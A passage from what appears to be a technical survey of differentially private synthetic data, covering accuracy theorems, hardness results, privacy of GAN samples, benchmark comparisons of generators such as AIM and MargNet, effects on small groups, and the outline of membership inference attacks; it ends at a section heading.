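3. It multiplies the weight of every row that meets the condition by exp((m − a)/(2n)), where m is the noisy count and a is the count that the current weights imply. It then rescales all the weights.

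If a hospital with 10,000 patients has a noisy count of 2,000 smokers and the model implies 1,000, the weight of every row describing a smoker rises by about 5% before rescaling. The algorithm outputs the weights averaged over all rounds. The privacy losses of the 2T private steps add up to ε, and the reweighting is post-processing.

The accuracy proof follows the relative entropy between the model and the real data, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. It starts at no more than log|X|, and each correction lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Large errors therefore cannot continue for many rounds. With high probability, the largest error on any query in the set Q, measured in records, is at most

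2n · √(log|X| / T) + 10T · log|Q| / ε

More rounds shrink the first term but leave less budget for each measurement, which raises the second. With 20 yes/no columns, all 3.5 billion conditions, a million records and an ε of 1, the bound is smallest at about 660 rounds. It is then about 435,000 records, or 43% of the table, which guarantees very little accuracy. With 100 million records, the bound falls to 9% of the table.

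Hardt and colleagues stress that the bound covers the worst possible data and queries. In their tests on range queries, MWEM was up to a thousand times as accurate as earlier methods. With δ above zero, MWEM's worst-case error in records grows with the square root of n instead of n^(2/3). No private algorithm can do much better, because an error well below that level would let an attacker reconstruct the data.

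Running time is a bigger obstacle. Each round updates a weight for every possible row, which is easy with 20 yes/no columns, where there are about a million possible rows, but impossible with the 98 census columns in the NIST contest. Hardt and colleagues wrote a second version that stores the weights as a product of smaller factors, and it handled real data with 2^77 possible rows. *Fast-MWEM* (2026) speeds up the choice of query, which otherwise requires scoring every query in every round.

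### Accuracy for statistics nobody listed in advance

The Net mechanism and MWEM need a list of queries, but a hospital may not know what researchers will want to compute. Newer theorems instead bound the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic tables. If each table is pictured as a pile of earth, this distance is the least average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other.

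A small Wasserstein distance keeps every Lipschitz statistic accurate. These statistics are averages of a function that changes no faster than the record does. Average age is one example. Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2022) point out in *Private measures, random walks, and synthetic data* that some clustering and classification methods also qualify. The share of patients over 65 is not Lipschitz, because a tiny change in a patient's age can move them across the cutoff.

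For n records with d numerical columns scaled between 0 and 1, Boedihardjo and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm whose error is about n^(−1/d) at a fixed ε. They also proved that no private algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. The rate is roughly the spacing between n points scattered at random, so the error is comparable to that from moving each record to its nearest neighbour.

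Adding independent noise to the counts does not reach this rate for a single column. The errors accumulate along the column, giving an error of about n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1). Boedihardjo and colleagues designed noise whose running total stays small, because later errors largely cancel earlier ones.

He, Vershynin and Zhu (2023), in *Algorithmically Effective Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, reached the optimal rate with a simpler and faster method. The method repeatedly cuts the space of possible records in half and counts the people in each region at every level. It adds noise to the counts, sets negative ones to zero, and adjusts them so that the counts for the two halves of a region add up to the count for the whole. For data with d ≥ 2 columns, the expected Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic data is at most a constant times (εn)^(−1/d).

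This rate is very slow with many columns. The figures below use ε = 1 and a constant of 1. The greatest possible distance between two records is also 1.

| Columns | Error with 10,000 records | Records needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.63 | 10^20 |

*Geometry-Adaptive Mechanisms for Private Synthetic Data* (2026) calls this the curse of dimensionality. One way to avoid it is to use structure in the data. *Differentially Private Low-dimensional Synthetic Data from High-dimensional Datasets* (2023) proves that if the records lie in a flat subspace of d′ dimensions, the rate depends on n through (εn)^(−1/d′). Twenty columns that are all combinations of three quantities would then behave more like three columns. The 2023 paper leaves open the extension to curved surfaces, and *Intrinsic-Dimensional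 Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* (2026) aims for error rates that depend on the data's own dimension.

The error can also fall faster if the synthetic data only has to be accurate for a smaller class of statistics. For smooth statistics, those with bounded derivatives up to some order K, He and colleagues cite an earlier method whose error falls as n^(−K/(2d+K)). With ten columns (d = 10) and K = 20, that is n^(−1/2), much faster than n^(−1/10). *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) looks for the best possible rates for such statistics.

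### Why accurate private rows can be hard to compute

All the general methods so far need either an enormous amount of computation or an enormous number of records when there are many columns. Ullman and Vadhan proved that this is unavoidable if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Under that assumption, no polynomial-time DP algorithm can produce synthetic rows that preserve all two-column marginals to within a certain constant error for every table of yes/no columns. Collecting more records does not help unless their number grows faster than any polynomial in the number of columns.

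The marginals are easy to release. With d columns there are at most (2d)² numbers, and a program can add noise to each one. Finding rows that match them is harder. The noisy counts may show that each condition in a long list holds for nearly every record, but finding even one row that satisfies most of those conditions at once can be computationally hard.

The proof builds a table from such puzzles.

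1. Each record contains a message and a valid digital signature, encoded so that anyone can check the signature through many small tests that each involve only a few columns.
2. Every real record passes all the tests, and this is visible in the marginals. Accurate synthetic data must therefore contain a row that passes most of them.
3. The encoding has so much redundancy that such a row can be decoded into a complete signed message. If the message is new, the program has forged a signature, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. If it is not new, the program has published somebody's record.

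An efficient program that is accurate on this table must therefore leak a real record, so the theorem also rules out much weaker kinds of privacy than DP. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, although Boedihardjo and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard. *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) extends this kind of hardness result to continuous data.

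The theorem does not contradict the fast algorithm of He and colleagues. With 20 yes/no columns, a million records and an ε of 1, that algorithm's bound is about 0.5, which guarantees almost nothing about the marginals. The theorem also does not apply to releases of noisy counts, such as CoRTeC's, unless someone tries to convert the counts into rows. Ullman and Vadhan also show that a modest change of format can avoid this limit. For queries on a fixed number of columns, a program can efficiently release private rows if analysts correct each average with a formula that depends on the query.

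### Why MST and AIM still work on real data

MST and AIM run efficiently and satisfy DP, so they would have to get some pair of columns badly wrong on the table of signatures. They do not guarantee accuracy on every possible table. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes this as the general response to the theorem, with later methods either using heuristics or restricting the data or the queries.

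Real tables are usually much simpler than encoded signatures. MST measures only enough pairs to connect the columns and infers the rest, which works when a few strong relationships account for most of the others. In the MST paper's census example, sex and school attendance were not measured together. McKenna and colleagues explain that the two are nearly independent among people with the same labour-force status, so a model built from the tables pairing each with labour-force status has the right structure. In the table of signatures, the tests relate the columns in ways that no small set of pairs can capture.

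The computational difficulty still appears as AIM's memory limit. On a dataset with many strong, overlapping relationships, that limit would stop AIM from measuring some of the tables it needs.

Other theorems cover easier versions of the problem. *Private sampling* (2021) reports that an efficient private algorithm exists if the synthetic data only has to preserve most marginals, not all, and that the problem is also tractable for typical data, as opposed to the worst case. A hospital can't learn from either result whether its own table is typical, so it still has to measure the accuracy of its release, and publishing that measurement uses some of the privacy budget.

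### Samples from an ordinary GAN

The privacy guarantees for DP-SGD, MST and similar methods cover the fitted model, but many organisations release only the synthetic rows and delete the model. The random numbers used to generate the rows then also hide some information about the training data, and several theorems address how much.

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, studied a GAN trained with no added noise. They proved that if it trains on n records and releases s rows, the rows satisfy (ε, δ)-DP with δ of order

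s / (n · ε · (1 − e^(−ε)))

The privacy guarantee gets stronger as the training set grows and weaker with each synthetic row drawn. Intuitively, a GAN that has learned the overall distribution well should not change much when one record among many changes.

But publishing real records gives about the same guarantee. An organisation that publishes s of its n records, chosen at random, satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = s/n. With 10,000 patients, releasing one synthetic row gives a δ of around 1/10,000, which is already too high, and releasing 10,000 rows gives a δ of around 1, which is no guarantee. Lin and colleagues conclude that a meaningful guarantee needs a technique such as DP-SGD or PATE.

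The theorem also makes demanding assumptions. The discriminator must be able to express the difference between any two possible generators, and training must come close to the best possible result. The program must also draw enough training samples, with repetition, to make a remaining error term negligible. That term grows with the number of weights in the discriminator. For 100,000 weights, and an output that changes by at most 1 when the weights move by a distance of 1, getting the term below 1/10,000 would take more than 10^21 draws.

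Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on membership inference, under similar assumptions. Even with unlimited samples, an attacker can achieve a true positive rate that exceeds the false positive rate by at most order n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training records. For 10,000 records, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, but the bound multiplies this by an unknown constant. The bound holds only on average over the training records.

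For a much simpler generator, sampling alone can give a reasonable ε. *On Rényi Differential Privacy in Statistics-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (Miura, Shibahara and colleagues, 2023) analyses a program that computes the exact means and covariances of a table and draws rows from the normal distribution with those means and covariances. With 10 million real records and 10 million synthetic ones, the rows satisfy (4.00, 10^−10)-DP under add/remove and (7.88, 10^−10)-DP under replace-one.

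In this result, the privacy loss per synthetic row shrinks roughly with the square of the number of original records, so the total loss for a synthetic table as large as the original shrinks only in proportion to that number. A hospital with 10,000 patients would have a Rényi loss at least a thousand times as large. The proof also requires the data to vary by a minimum amount in every direction. If one column is almost determined by the others, a single exceptional patient can change the bell curve noticeably.

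### Keeping a private model secret

A hospital could instead train its model with DP and also keep the model secret. In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this secrecy gives more privacy than the model's own guarantee. They studied linear regression, where they could do the calculation exactly.

If an attacker can choose the generator's random input (the seed), a single synthetic row can leak as much as the whole model. A service that lets customers supply their own seeds therefore gains no privacy by hiding the model. If the seeds are random and secret, a limited number of rows leaks less than the whole model.

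That limit is severe for ordinary DP. In *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026) show that to get a δ below 1/n from the earlier theorem, the number of released rows must be far smaller than d/(k²n²), where d is the width of the model, k is the number of columns and n is the number of training records. With 10,000 training records, releasing one single-column row would require a width far above 100 million.

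The 2026 paper removes this restriction for linear generators. In the simplest case, the model is a vector of d weights, to which the program has added Gaussian noise. To make a row with one column, the program draws d random numbers from a bell curve, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. These sums follow a bell curve centred at zero, whose spread depends only on the length of the weight vector. An attacker with unlimited rows can learn that length exactly, but nothing about the vector's direction. If changing one patient's record mostly changes the direction, it has little effect on the synthetic rows.

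However, Proposition 4.3 of the paper shows that in the worst case, releasing unlimited rows leaks as much as releasing the model. This can happen when the arrow is extremely long and changing one record makes it slightly longer without turning it. The noise in the other directions hardly affects the length, so the rows reveal the whole change.

A useful theorem therefore has to assume a limit on the weights. Let R be the length of the arrow before noise, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and take the larger value for the two neighbouring datasets. When one record has only a small effect on the weights, the Rényi divergence for unlimited rows is at most this fraction of the divergence for the model:

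2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

| R | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Large gains require a lot of noise. In d dimensions, the noise has a length of about √d on the same scale. The formula guarantees at least a halving of the loss only if R² is at most (d − 1)/2, so the noise must be at least 1.4 times as long as the weight vector it hides. Hiding the model therefore helps most when the noise is already larger than the weights, and the synthetic data are then likely to be poor.

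Pierquin and colleagues also prove a bound that holds when one record has a larger effect, but this bound shrinks more slowly as d grows and does not always improve on the model's own guarantee. To claim either bound for every dataset, a program must enforce the limit on the weights, for example by clipping them or penalising large weights in a regression.

These theorems do not cover neural networks, so Pierquin and colleagues tested VAEs trained with DP-SGD. They used two tables, each with four records and three binary columns. One table had one record of all ones and three of all zeros, and the other had two of each. They trained 3,000 VAEs to teach an attack to recognise which table a synthetic dataset came from, and used another 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The VAEs' codes were 4 to 128 numbers long, and the synthetic datasets had 10 to 1,000 rows. Only eight rows are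 possible, so the attack could learn their frequencies almost perfectly.

The attack's AUC rose at first with the number of synthetic rows but soon levelled off, as the linear theory predicts. It levelled off at a lower value for VAEs with longer codes. This suggests that hiding a neural network can also limit the leak, but the theorem requires limits on the weights, which the program did not impose. Longer codes also add weights and therefore total noise, which may have weakened the attack simply by making the VAEs worse.

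The privacy setting was also very loose. Each VAE trained for 50 steps on the full table with a noise multiplier of 1, which gives a μ of at least 7 by the square-root rule. At that level, the formal guarantee allows an almost perfect attack, so the measured leak could easily fall below that limit. The experiment does not show how far below the guarantee the leak would fall at an ε of 1. Until a theorem covers such networks, a hospital that trains one with DP-SGD and publishes only its samples still has to report the full ε of the model.

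## Benchmarks of how useful the private data is

A hospital cannot use the accuracy theorems to predict how well a generator will reproduce its patients' data, so researchers rely on experiments. They fit several generators to public datasets at a stated ε, draw synthetic rows and measure how well those rows replace the real ones. Models built from marginals have mostly outperformed GANs in these benchmarks, but researchers have more recently argued that the ranking depends on the data.

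### What the scores measure

The simplest measure is the error on marginals. For each pair of columns, a researcher converts the real and synthetic counts to shares of all records, adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. The result, called total variation distance, is 0 for identical tables and 1 for tables with no overlap. Suppose the hospital compares smoking with diabetes:

| Patients | Real share | Synthetic share |
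|---|---|---|
| Smokers with diabetes | 10% | 7% |
| Smokers without diabetes | 20% | 23% |
| Non-smokers with diabetes | 15% | 18% |
| Non-smokers without diabetes | 55% | 52% |

The distance between the real and synthetic tables is only 0.06, and both have 30% smokers and 25% diabetics. But in the real data, 33% of smokers have diabetes, compared with 21% of non-smokers. In the synthetic data, the figures are 23% and 26%, so a researcher would miss the link.

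A range query measures the share of records that meet several conditions, such as being aged 40 to 59, smoking and having diabetes. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the absolute error over queries on three columns at a time. Most of these shares are small, so an error that looks tiny can be large relative to the share. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, an error of 0.005, or half a percentage point, is half the true share.

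The third common measure is how well a classifier trained on synthetic rows performs on real records that the generator never received. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that are flagged). Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, on a bank's marketing records, classifiers trained on PrivSyn's data were 88% accurate, but their AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so they had learned little more than to predict the common outcome.

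*Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Rosenblatt, Liu and colleagues, 2020) benchmarks private GANs with two further measures. The first is how hard it is for a trained classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones. The harder it is, the more similar the two datasets are. The second is whether prediction methods rank in the same order on synthetic data as on real data, which matters to anyone choosing a method with synthetic data.

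A generator can do well on one measure and badly on another. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore designed QUAIL for cases where it is known in advance which column users will want to predict. QUAIL uses part of the privacy budget to train a private classifier for that column and the rest to train a generator for the other columns. The classifier then labels the synthetic rows. Any gain depended heavily on the generator used with QUAIL.

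### The 2018 NIST challenge

The NIST contest that MST's forerunner won was an early public comparison of these methods. Competitors entered three matches on the programming platform Topcoder, and NIST required every solution to satisfy DP. Topcoder advertised up to $150,000 in prizes across the series.

Each match in the NIST synthetic data challenge had two stages, according to the organisers' slides on HeroX, a website for prize contests. For five weeks, teams submitted synthetic data and received provisional scores. Over the next three weeks, evaluators ran the teams' programs on data the teams had not seen and examined the source code. Because the practice data counted as public, teams could refine their designs without using any of the privacy budget for the final records. UMass' *Ryan McKenna has won NIST Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge* (2019) reports that the tests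 included clustering, classification and regression.

HeroX published these scores for the five winners of the final match. The first-match scores come from an earlier HeroX announcement.

| Team | First match | Final match |
|---|---|---|
| McKenna | 664,623 | 902,307 |
| DPSyn | 736,780 | 870,097 |
| PrivBayes | 82,414 | 823,512 |
| Gardn999 | not in the top five | 768,802 |
| UCLANESL (the GAN entry) | 93,955 | 541,494 |

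The top three teams all built their data from noisy marginals. PrivBayes reached 91% of the winning score, and the GAN entry finished fifth with 60%. In the first match, the GAN had narrowly beaten PrivBayes, and both were far behind the leaders. PrivBayes was already a published method by then, so its tenfold rise suggests that a team's engineering mattered a great deal, although the matches also differed in difficulty.

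One GAN from one team is weak evidence about GANs in general. The entry's privacy is also in doubt, because Annamalai and colleagues later found a violation in its code.

### The 2025 benchmark

Chen, Li and colleagues tested eight generators on five datasets at ε values of 0.2, 1 and 5, with a δ of 0.00001, and averaged the results of five runs. ACSincome (10 columns) and ACSemploy (17 columns) come from US census data. Bank has 16 columns about a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, Higgs-small has 28 measurements of simulated particles, and Loan has 42 columns about loans from the company LendingClub. The datasets range from about 38,000 to 135,000 records. All the generators received data with the same bins and merged categories, so the ranking could not be due to differences in preparation.

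Four of the generators have not been described yet. PrivMRF, like AIM, selects marginals in rounds and fits them with Private-PGM, but it starts from a carefully chosen set of marginals. RAP++ represents the synthetic rows as numbers and optimises them to match the noisy measurements. Private-GSD changes and recombines rows at random and keeps the changes that improve the match. TabDDPM is a diffusion model for tables, which Chen and colleagues trained with DP-SGD.

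The table gives F1 scores at ε = 1. The last row is for classifiers trained on the real records.

| Generator | ACSincome | ACSemploy | Bank | Higgs-small | Loan | Minutes on Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 187 |
| PrivMRF | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 13 |
| RAP++ | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 2,349 |
| Private-GSD | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 306 |
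| GEM | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 9 |
| DP-MERF | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 1 |
| PrivSyn | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 14 |
| TabDDPM | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 32 |
| Real data | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.54 | |

AIM and PrivMRF rank first or close to it on every dataset, and on three of the five their scores are within 0.02 of the real data's. They also have low errors on marginals and range queries. Increasing the privacy budget helps surprisingly little. Between ε = 0.2 and ε = 5, AIM's score rises from 0.76 to 0.78 on ACSincome and from 0.67 to 0.71 on Bank.

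A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. On Loan, AIM's F1 score is almost as good as that of the real data, but its average error on pairs of columns, measured against the held-out records, is 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the real training records. On ACSincome, PrivSyn's error on pairs is 0.12, about half that of RAP++, yet classifiers trained on its data are useless. Chen and colleagues suspect that PrivSyn adjusts its rows to one marginal at a time and loses the overall pattern.

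They describe both AIM and PrivMRF as accurate but slow, though AIM took up to 645 minutes and PrivMRF never took more than 14. These times are not strictly comparable, because AIM ran on ordinary processors and PrivMRF on graphics processors. AIM also slows down as the privacy budget grows, because it can measure more marginals and has to fit a larger model. On ACSemploy it took 11 minutes at ε = 1 and 444 at ε = 5.

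The benchmark does not test GANs. Chen and colleagues left out DPGAN, DP-CGAN, PATE-GAN, DP-CTGAN and the NIST entry because earlier results had been poor. GEM and DP-MERF, which they call "GAN-based", train a network to match noisy statistics and have no discriminator. The benchmark therefore provides no new evidence against GANs, although TabDDPM's results are evidence that DP-SGD works badly for at least one neural model of tables.

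Another experiment suggests that neural networks have some advantages. Chen and colleagues tested several fitting methods on the marginals that PrivSyn selects, which are numerous and overlap heavily. Private-PGM could not handle them on the three larger datasets, but a neural network could. At ε = 1, the network scored 0.63 on Bank, compared with 0.47 for PrivSyn's own fitting method.

### Tables with many columns

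Ganev, Xu and De Cristofaro (2023) published the first of the critiques, *Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models*. They trained about 21,000 models on ten datasets, using PrivBayes, MST, PATE-GAN, DP-WGAN (the GAN from the NIST contest) and a baseline that measures each column separately. They tested up to 1,024 columns, compared with at most 41 in earlier benchmarks.

Training times on artificial tables of 16,000 rows grew at very different rates. The blanks mark models that the researchers did not train because training would have taken more than an hour.

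| Columns | PrivBayes | MST | DP-WGAN | PATE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1 min | 3 min | 0.8 min | 0.8 min |
| 128 | 2 min | 36 min | 4 min | 1 min |
| 256 | 34 min | | 6 min | 2 min |
| 1,024 | | | 24 min | 10 min |

Ganev and colleagues conclude that MST cannot handle more than 128 columns in practice, but this limit depends on their one-hour cap on running time. MST took 4.7 times as long for 128 columns as for 64, and if it slowed by the same factor again, 256 columns would take nearly three hours. That is too long for a study of thousands of models, but a hospital preparing a single release could wait. They did not test AIM, whose running times in the 2025 benchmark suggest that it would reach the cap with far fewer columns.

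The number of rows has the opposite effect. Increasing it from 250 to 128,000 left MST's running time at about three minutes but raised PATE-GAN's from about a second to 13 minutes.

MST reproduced simple statistics best. PATE-GAN did better on some harder tasks, including a census dataset where 93.8% of people earn less than $50,000. With at least 8,000 training records, its F1 score there stayed close to 0.35, on average more than double the scores of PrivBayes and MST. With more records, classifiers trained on MST's data became more accurate overall but worse at finding high earners. Ganev and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since MST fits only about 40 of the more than 800 pairs of columns.

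These results are weaker evidence for GANs than they appear. An F1 score of 0.35 is still low, and the only classifier was logistic regression, a simple model. More seriously, Ganev and two colleagues later failed to reproduce PATE-GAN's published scores, and the privacy leaks they found in its public code may have given it an unfair advantage at the same stated ε.

Reducing the number of columns can also make up for MST's slowness. Ganev and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 100, used MST to generate images of that size, and enlarged them to 784 pixels. Classifiers trained on the results did about as well as those trained on PATE-GAN's full-size images.

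Ganev and colleagues also found that adding noise sometimes improves the synthetic data. With 4,000 records or fewer, MST reproduced the correlations between neighbouring columns better at ε values of 10 and above than without differential privacy. The researchers think a little noise keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

### MargNet

MargNet, which Chen, Gong and Wang presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026, combines a neural network with AIM's way of choosing marginals.

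Like AIM, the method measures the single columns first and then works in rounds. In each round it chooses a table that the model reproduces badly, measures it with noise and refits the model. It also uses AIM's score, budget split and check on the total, so it satisfies ρ-zCDP. But it chooses only pairs of columns, raises the budget per round only after selecting a pair for the first time, and trains a neural network on the noisy tables instead of fitting them with Private-PGM.

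Counting rows normally gives a network no gradient to learn from. MargNet's rows therefore contain probabilities, such as 70% smoker and 30% non-smoker, and the program averages these over a batch to get its version of each table. It then minimises

Σ w_i · ‖M_i(D′) − y_i‖²

where y_i is a noisy table, M_i(D′) is the same table computed from the batch, and w_i is its weight. Less noisy tables get more weight. A newly added table has its weight multiplied by the number of columns, so that the older tables do not drown it out.

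AIM has to limit how many overlapping pairs of columns it measures, because measuring too many makes Private-PGM store large cliques. MargNet stores only the network's weights, so it can fit every pair if the privacy budget allows. This difference should matter most when almost all the columns are strongly related, as with readings from several sensors on one body.

Chen, Gong and Wang tested this on artificial data with 10, 30 or 50 columns, in which every pair had a correlation of 0.8, and on Adult, whose columns are mostly weakly related. The table gives the average error on pairs of columns.

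| Data | Epsilon | AIM | MargNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| Adult | 10 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 10 correlated columns | 10 | 0.233 | 0.224 |
| 30 correlated columns | 2 | 0.209 | 0.198 |
| 30 correlated columns | 10 | 0.161 | 0.132 |
| 50 correlated columns | 10 | 0.163 | 0.121 |

AIM also did better on two other weakly correlated datasets, though MargNet was about seven times as fast on average. On Adult at ε = 1, classifiers trained on AIM's data had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for MargNet. When the columns were strongly correlated, MargNet did better in most settings. With 30 columns and ε = 10, it measured every pair of columns, while AIM measured about 20% of them.

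To test the fitting separately from the choice of marginals, Chen, Gong and Wang gave Private-PGM and the network the same randomly chosen pairs of attributes. Private-PGM always reproduced the measured pairs more accurately. For unmeasured pairs, it was more accurate on Adult but less accurate on the correlated data, where maximum entropy is a poor assumption because all the attributes are related.

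The evidence for MargNet on real data comes from a single dataset, PAMAP2, which has 39 columns of body-sensor readings. MargNet beat AIM on it at ε values of 5 and above. Each record was one moment's readings, so the privacy guarantee applies to a single moment and not to the person wearing the sensors. On the artificial data, too, MargNet's lead is largest at ε = 10, where the formal guarantee is weakest. Chen, Gong and Wang themselves warn against treating the pattern as a universal rule.

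A hospital also has no simple test for which kind of data it has. In the artificial data with 30 columns, MargNet's advantage appeared at correlations of about 0.3, but average correlation can be misleading in real tables. The Loan and PAMAP2 datasets have almost the same average correlation between numerical columns (0.12 and 0.13), yet their average mutual information, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.03 and 0.09. Calculating either measure on the hospital's own records would use some of the privacy budget.

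MargNet uses neither a discriminator nor DP-SGD, so its success is not evidence that private GANs work well. The one GAN in the same experiments, DP-CTGAN, was almost useless on the weakly correlated datasets at ε values up to 5.

### What averages hide about small groups

A good average score can hide large errors for minorities. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) tested PrivBayes, DP-WGAN and PATE-GAN on Adult, Texas hospital records, shopping records and images of digits. At each setting, they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic datasets from each generator.

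PrivBayes made small groups larger, which is called a Robin Hood effect. The cause is probably the step that sets negative counts to zero. In the earlier PrivBayes example with 20 columns and ε = 1, the noise on each count has an average size of 80. A cell of 5 people often gets a negative count, which this step raises to zero, but the step doesn't lower counts that are too high. The average count for that cell is therefore about 43. A cell of 2,000 people almost never gets a negative count, so its average stays at 2,000 until rescaling the table shrinks it slightly.

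PATE-GAN instead made small groups smaller, which is called a Matthew effect. When women made up less than 10% of the Adult records, it generated almost no women at most values of ε. When the researchers cut the number of 8s among the digits to a tenth, it produced no 8s, even without privacy noise. DP-WGAN had mixed effects.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy for the minority than for the majority, whether the generator enlarged or shrank the minority group. PrivBayes's extra rows come largely from noise, so they contain little information about the people they are meant to represent. The harm can also spread to larger groups that resemble a small one. In a milder test, with a quarter of the usual number of 8s, classifiers became worse at recognising 2s, 5s and 9s, perhaps because these digits look similar to 8s.

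The smaller the group, the weaker the privacy has to be to avoid this. Classifiers trained with DP directly on the real Adult records had the same problem. With equal numbers of men and women, accuracy fell more for women than for men only at ε values of 0.1 and below. This happened at ε values of 10 and below when women made up 5% of the records, and at 100 and below when they made up 1%.

PATE-GAN also produced correlations that were absent from its training data. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro balanced the records so that sex was unrelated to income in Adult and to the length of hospital stays in Texas, but at ε values of 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN's synthetic rows showed a link in both datasets. A researcher who relied on those rows could report a difference between men and women that does not exist.

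### Bins and ranges

The choice of bins affects the scores of every method based on marginals. In the 2025 benchmark, Chen, Li and colleagues compared two ways of making bins. Uniform binning divided each column's range into 100 equal parts, which uses no privacy budget if the range is public. PrivTree keeps splitting intervals until each contains only a small number of records, and it uses some of the privacy budget on the noisy counts that guide the splits.

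On Higgs-small at ε = 1, PrivTree made between 6 and 18 bins per column. The results for AIM and GEM were:

| Generator and bins | F1 score | Range-query error | Error on pairs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, uniform | 0.65 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 18 |
| AIM, PrivTree | 0.67 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 690 |
| GEM, uniform | 0.54 | 0.061 | 0.55 | 6 |
| GEM, PrivTree | 0.56 | 0.019 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

Fewer bins mean less noise, which helps classifiers, but a range query that cuts through a wide bin becomes less accurate. Changing the bins nearly halved GEM's error on pairs, a bigger improvement than many new algorithms achieve. AIM improved little and took 38 times as long, probably because it could measure more tables when they were smaller, and so built larger cliques.

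On Chen, Gong and Wang's strongly correlated data, DP-CTGAN surprisingly beat every other method at ε values up to 0.2. They attribute this to PrivTree, which can make too few bins at low privacy budgets. DP-CTGAN produces continuous values and did not depend on PrivTree's bins.

The range may be a bigger problem. Suppose the hospital's table includes bills, and the only limits it can justify from public knowledge are $0 and $10 million. With 100 uniform bins, each bin is $100,000 wide, and nearly every patient falls into the first. Estimating the range privately would give much better bins but leave less privacy budget for the marginals. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), by Ganev and three colleagues, measures how such choices affect synthetic data when the whole process is private. The 2025 benchmark instead treats ranges and categories as public, so its scores exclude any accuracy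 lost in setting the range.

### Why a high score is not evidence of privacy

A generator that copied its training records would have topped the 2025 benchmark, as the last row of the table of F1 scores shows.

A programming error can have a similar but smaller effect, because code that adds too little noise produces more accurate rows. While preparing their study of small groups, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro found and fixed a bug in an open-source version of PrivBayes. The bug broke the DP guarantee, but F1 scores would not have revealed it.

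Tuning can also make a method look better than it would be in practice. Chen, Li and colleagues used different training settings for different datasets, such as 50 rounds of selection for GEM on ACSincome and 210 on Loan. Ganev, Xu and De Cristofaro used default settings, partly because tuning uses up privacy budget. The defaults may have made some methods look worse than they are.

Low usefulness does not make synthetic data more private. On the Loan dataset, TabDDPM's F1 score was 0.24 and AIM's was 0.52 at all three values of ε, although the privacy guarantee is far weaker at ε = 5 than at ε = 0.2.

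## Attacks that use only the released synthetic data

Researchers also attack the generators, because benchmark scores are not evidence of privacy. A hospital would usually publish only synthetic rows and keep the model, so a black-box attacker is the most realistic kind. Researchers generally assume that this attacker knows which program produced the rows and can run it on other data, because an organisation cannot count on keeping its method secret.

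### How a membership attack works

Suppose an attacker has the full record of one patient, the target, and wants to know whether she was in the hospital's table. The attacker also has a reference dataset of similar people, perhaps from another hospital. The standard attack has five steps.

1. Draw many training sets from the reference data, each as large as the hospital's table.
2. Train the hospital's kind of generator on each set twice, once with the target's record and once without it. Researchers call these practice generators shadow models.
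3. Draw synthetic tables from every shadow model, label them "with" or "without", and reduce each table to a short list of numbers, its features.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the features.
5. Compute the same features for the hospital's release and apply the classifier to them.

Attacks that use only the released synthetic data are hard because one record among thousands barely changes a generator, and the attacker sees only one release. They work only if the target's record affects some feature of the training data and the generator preserves that effect in its output.

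To measure an attack, researchers generate many releases themselves, as the hospital would, half of them from tables that contain the target, and count how often the attack is right. Its advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, no attack can have an advantage above 0.46. Another common measure is the AUC, here the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a release that used the target's record than to one that did not.

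### Summaries, counts and densities

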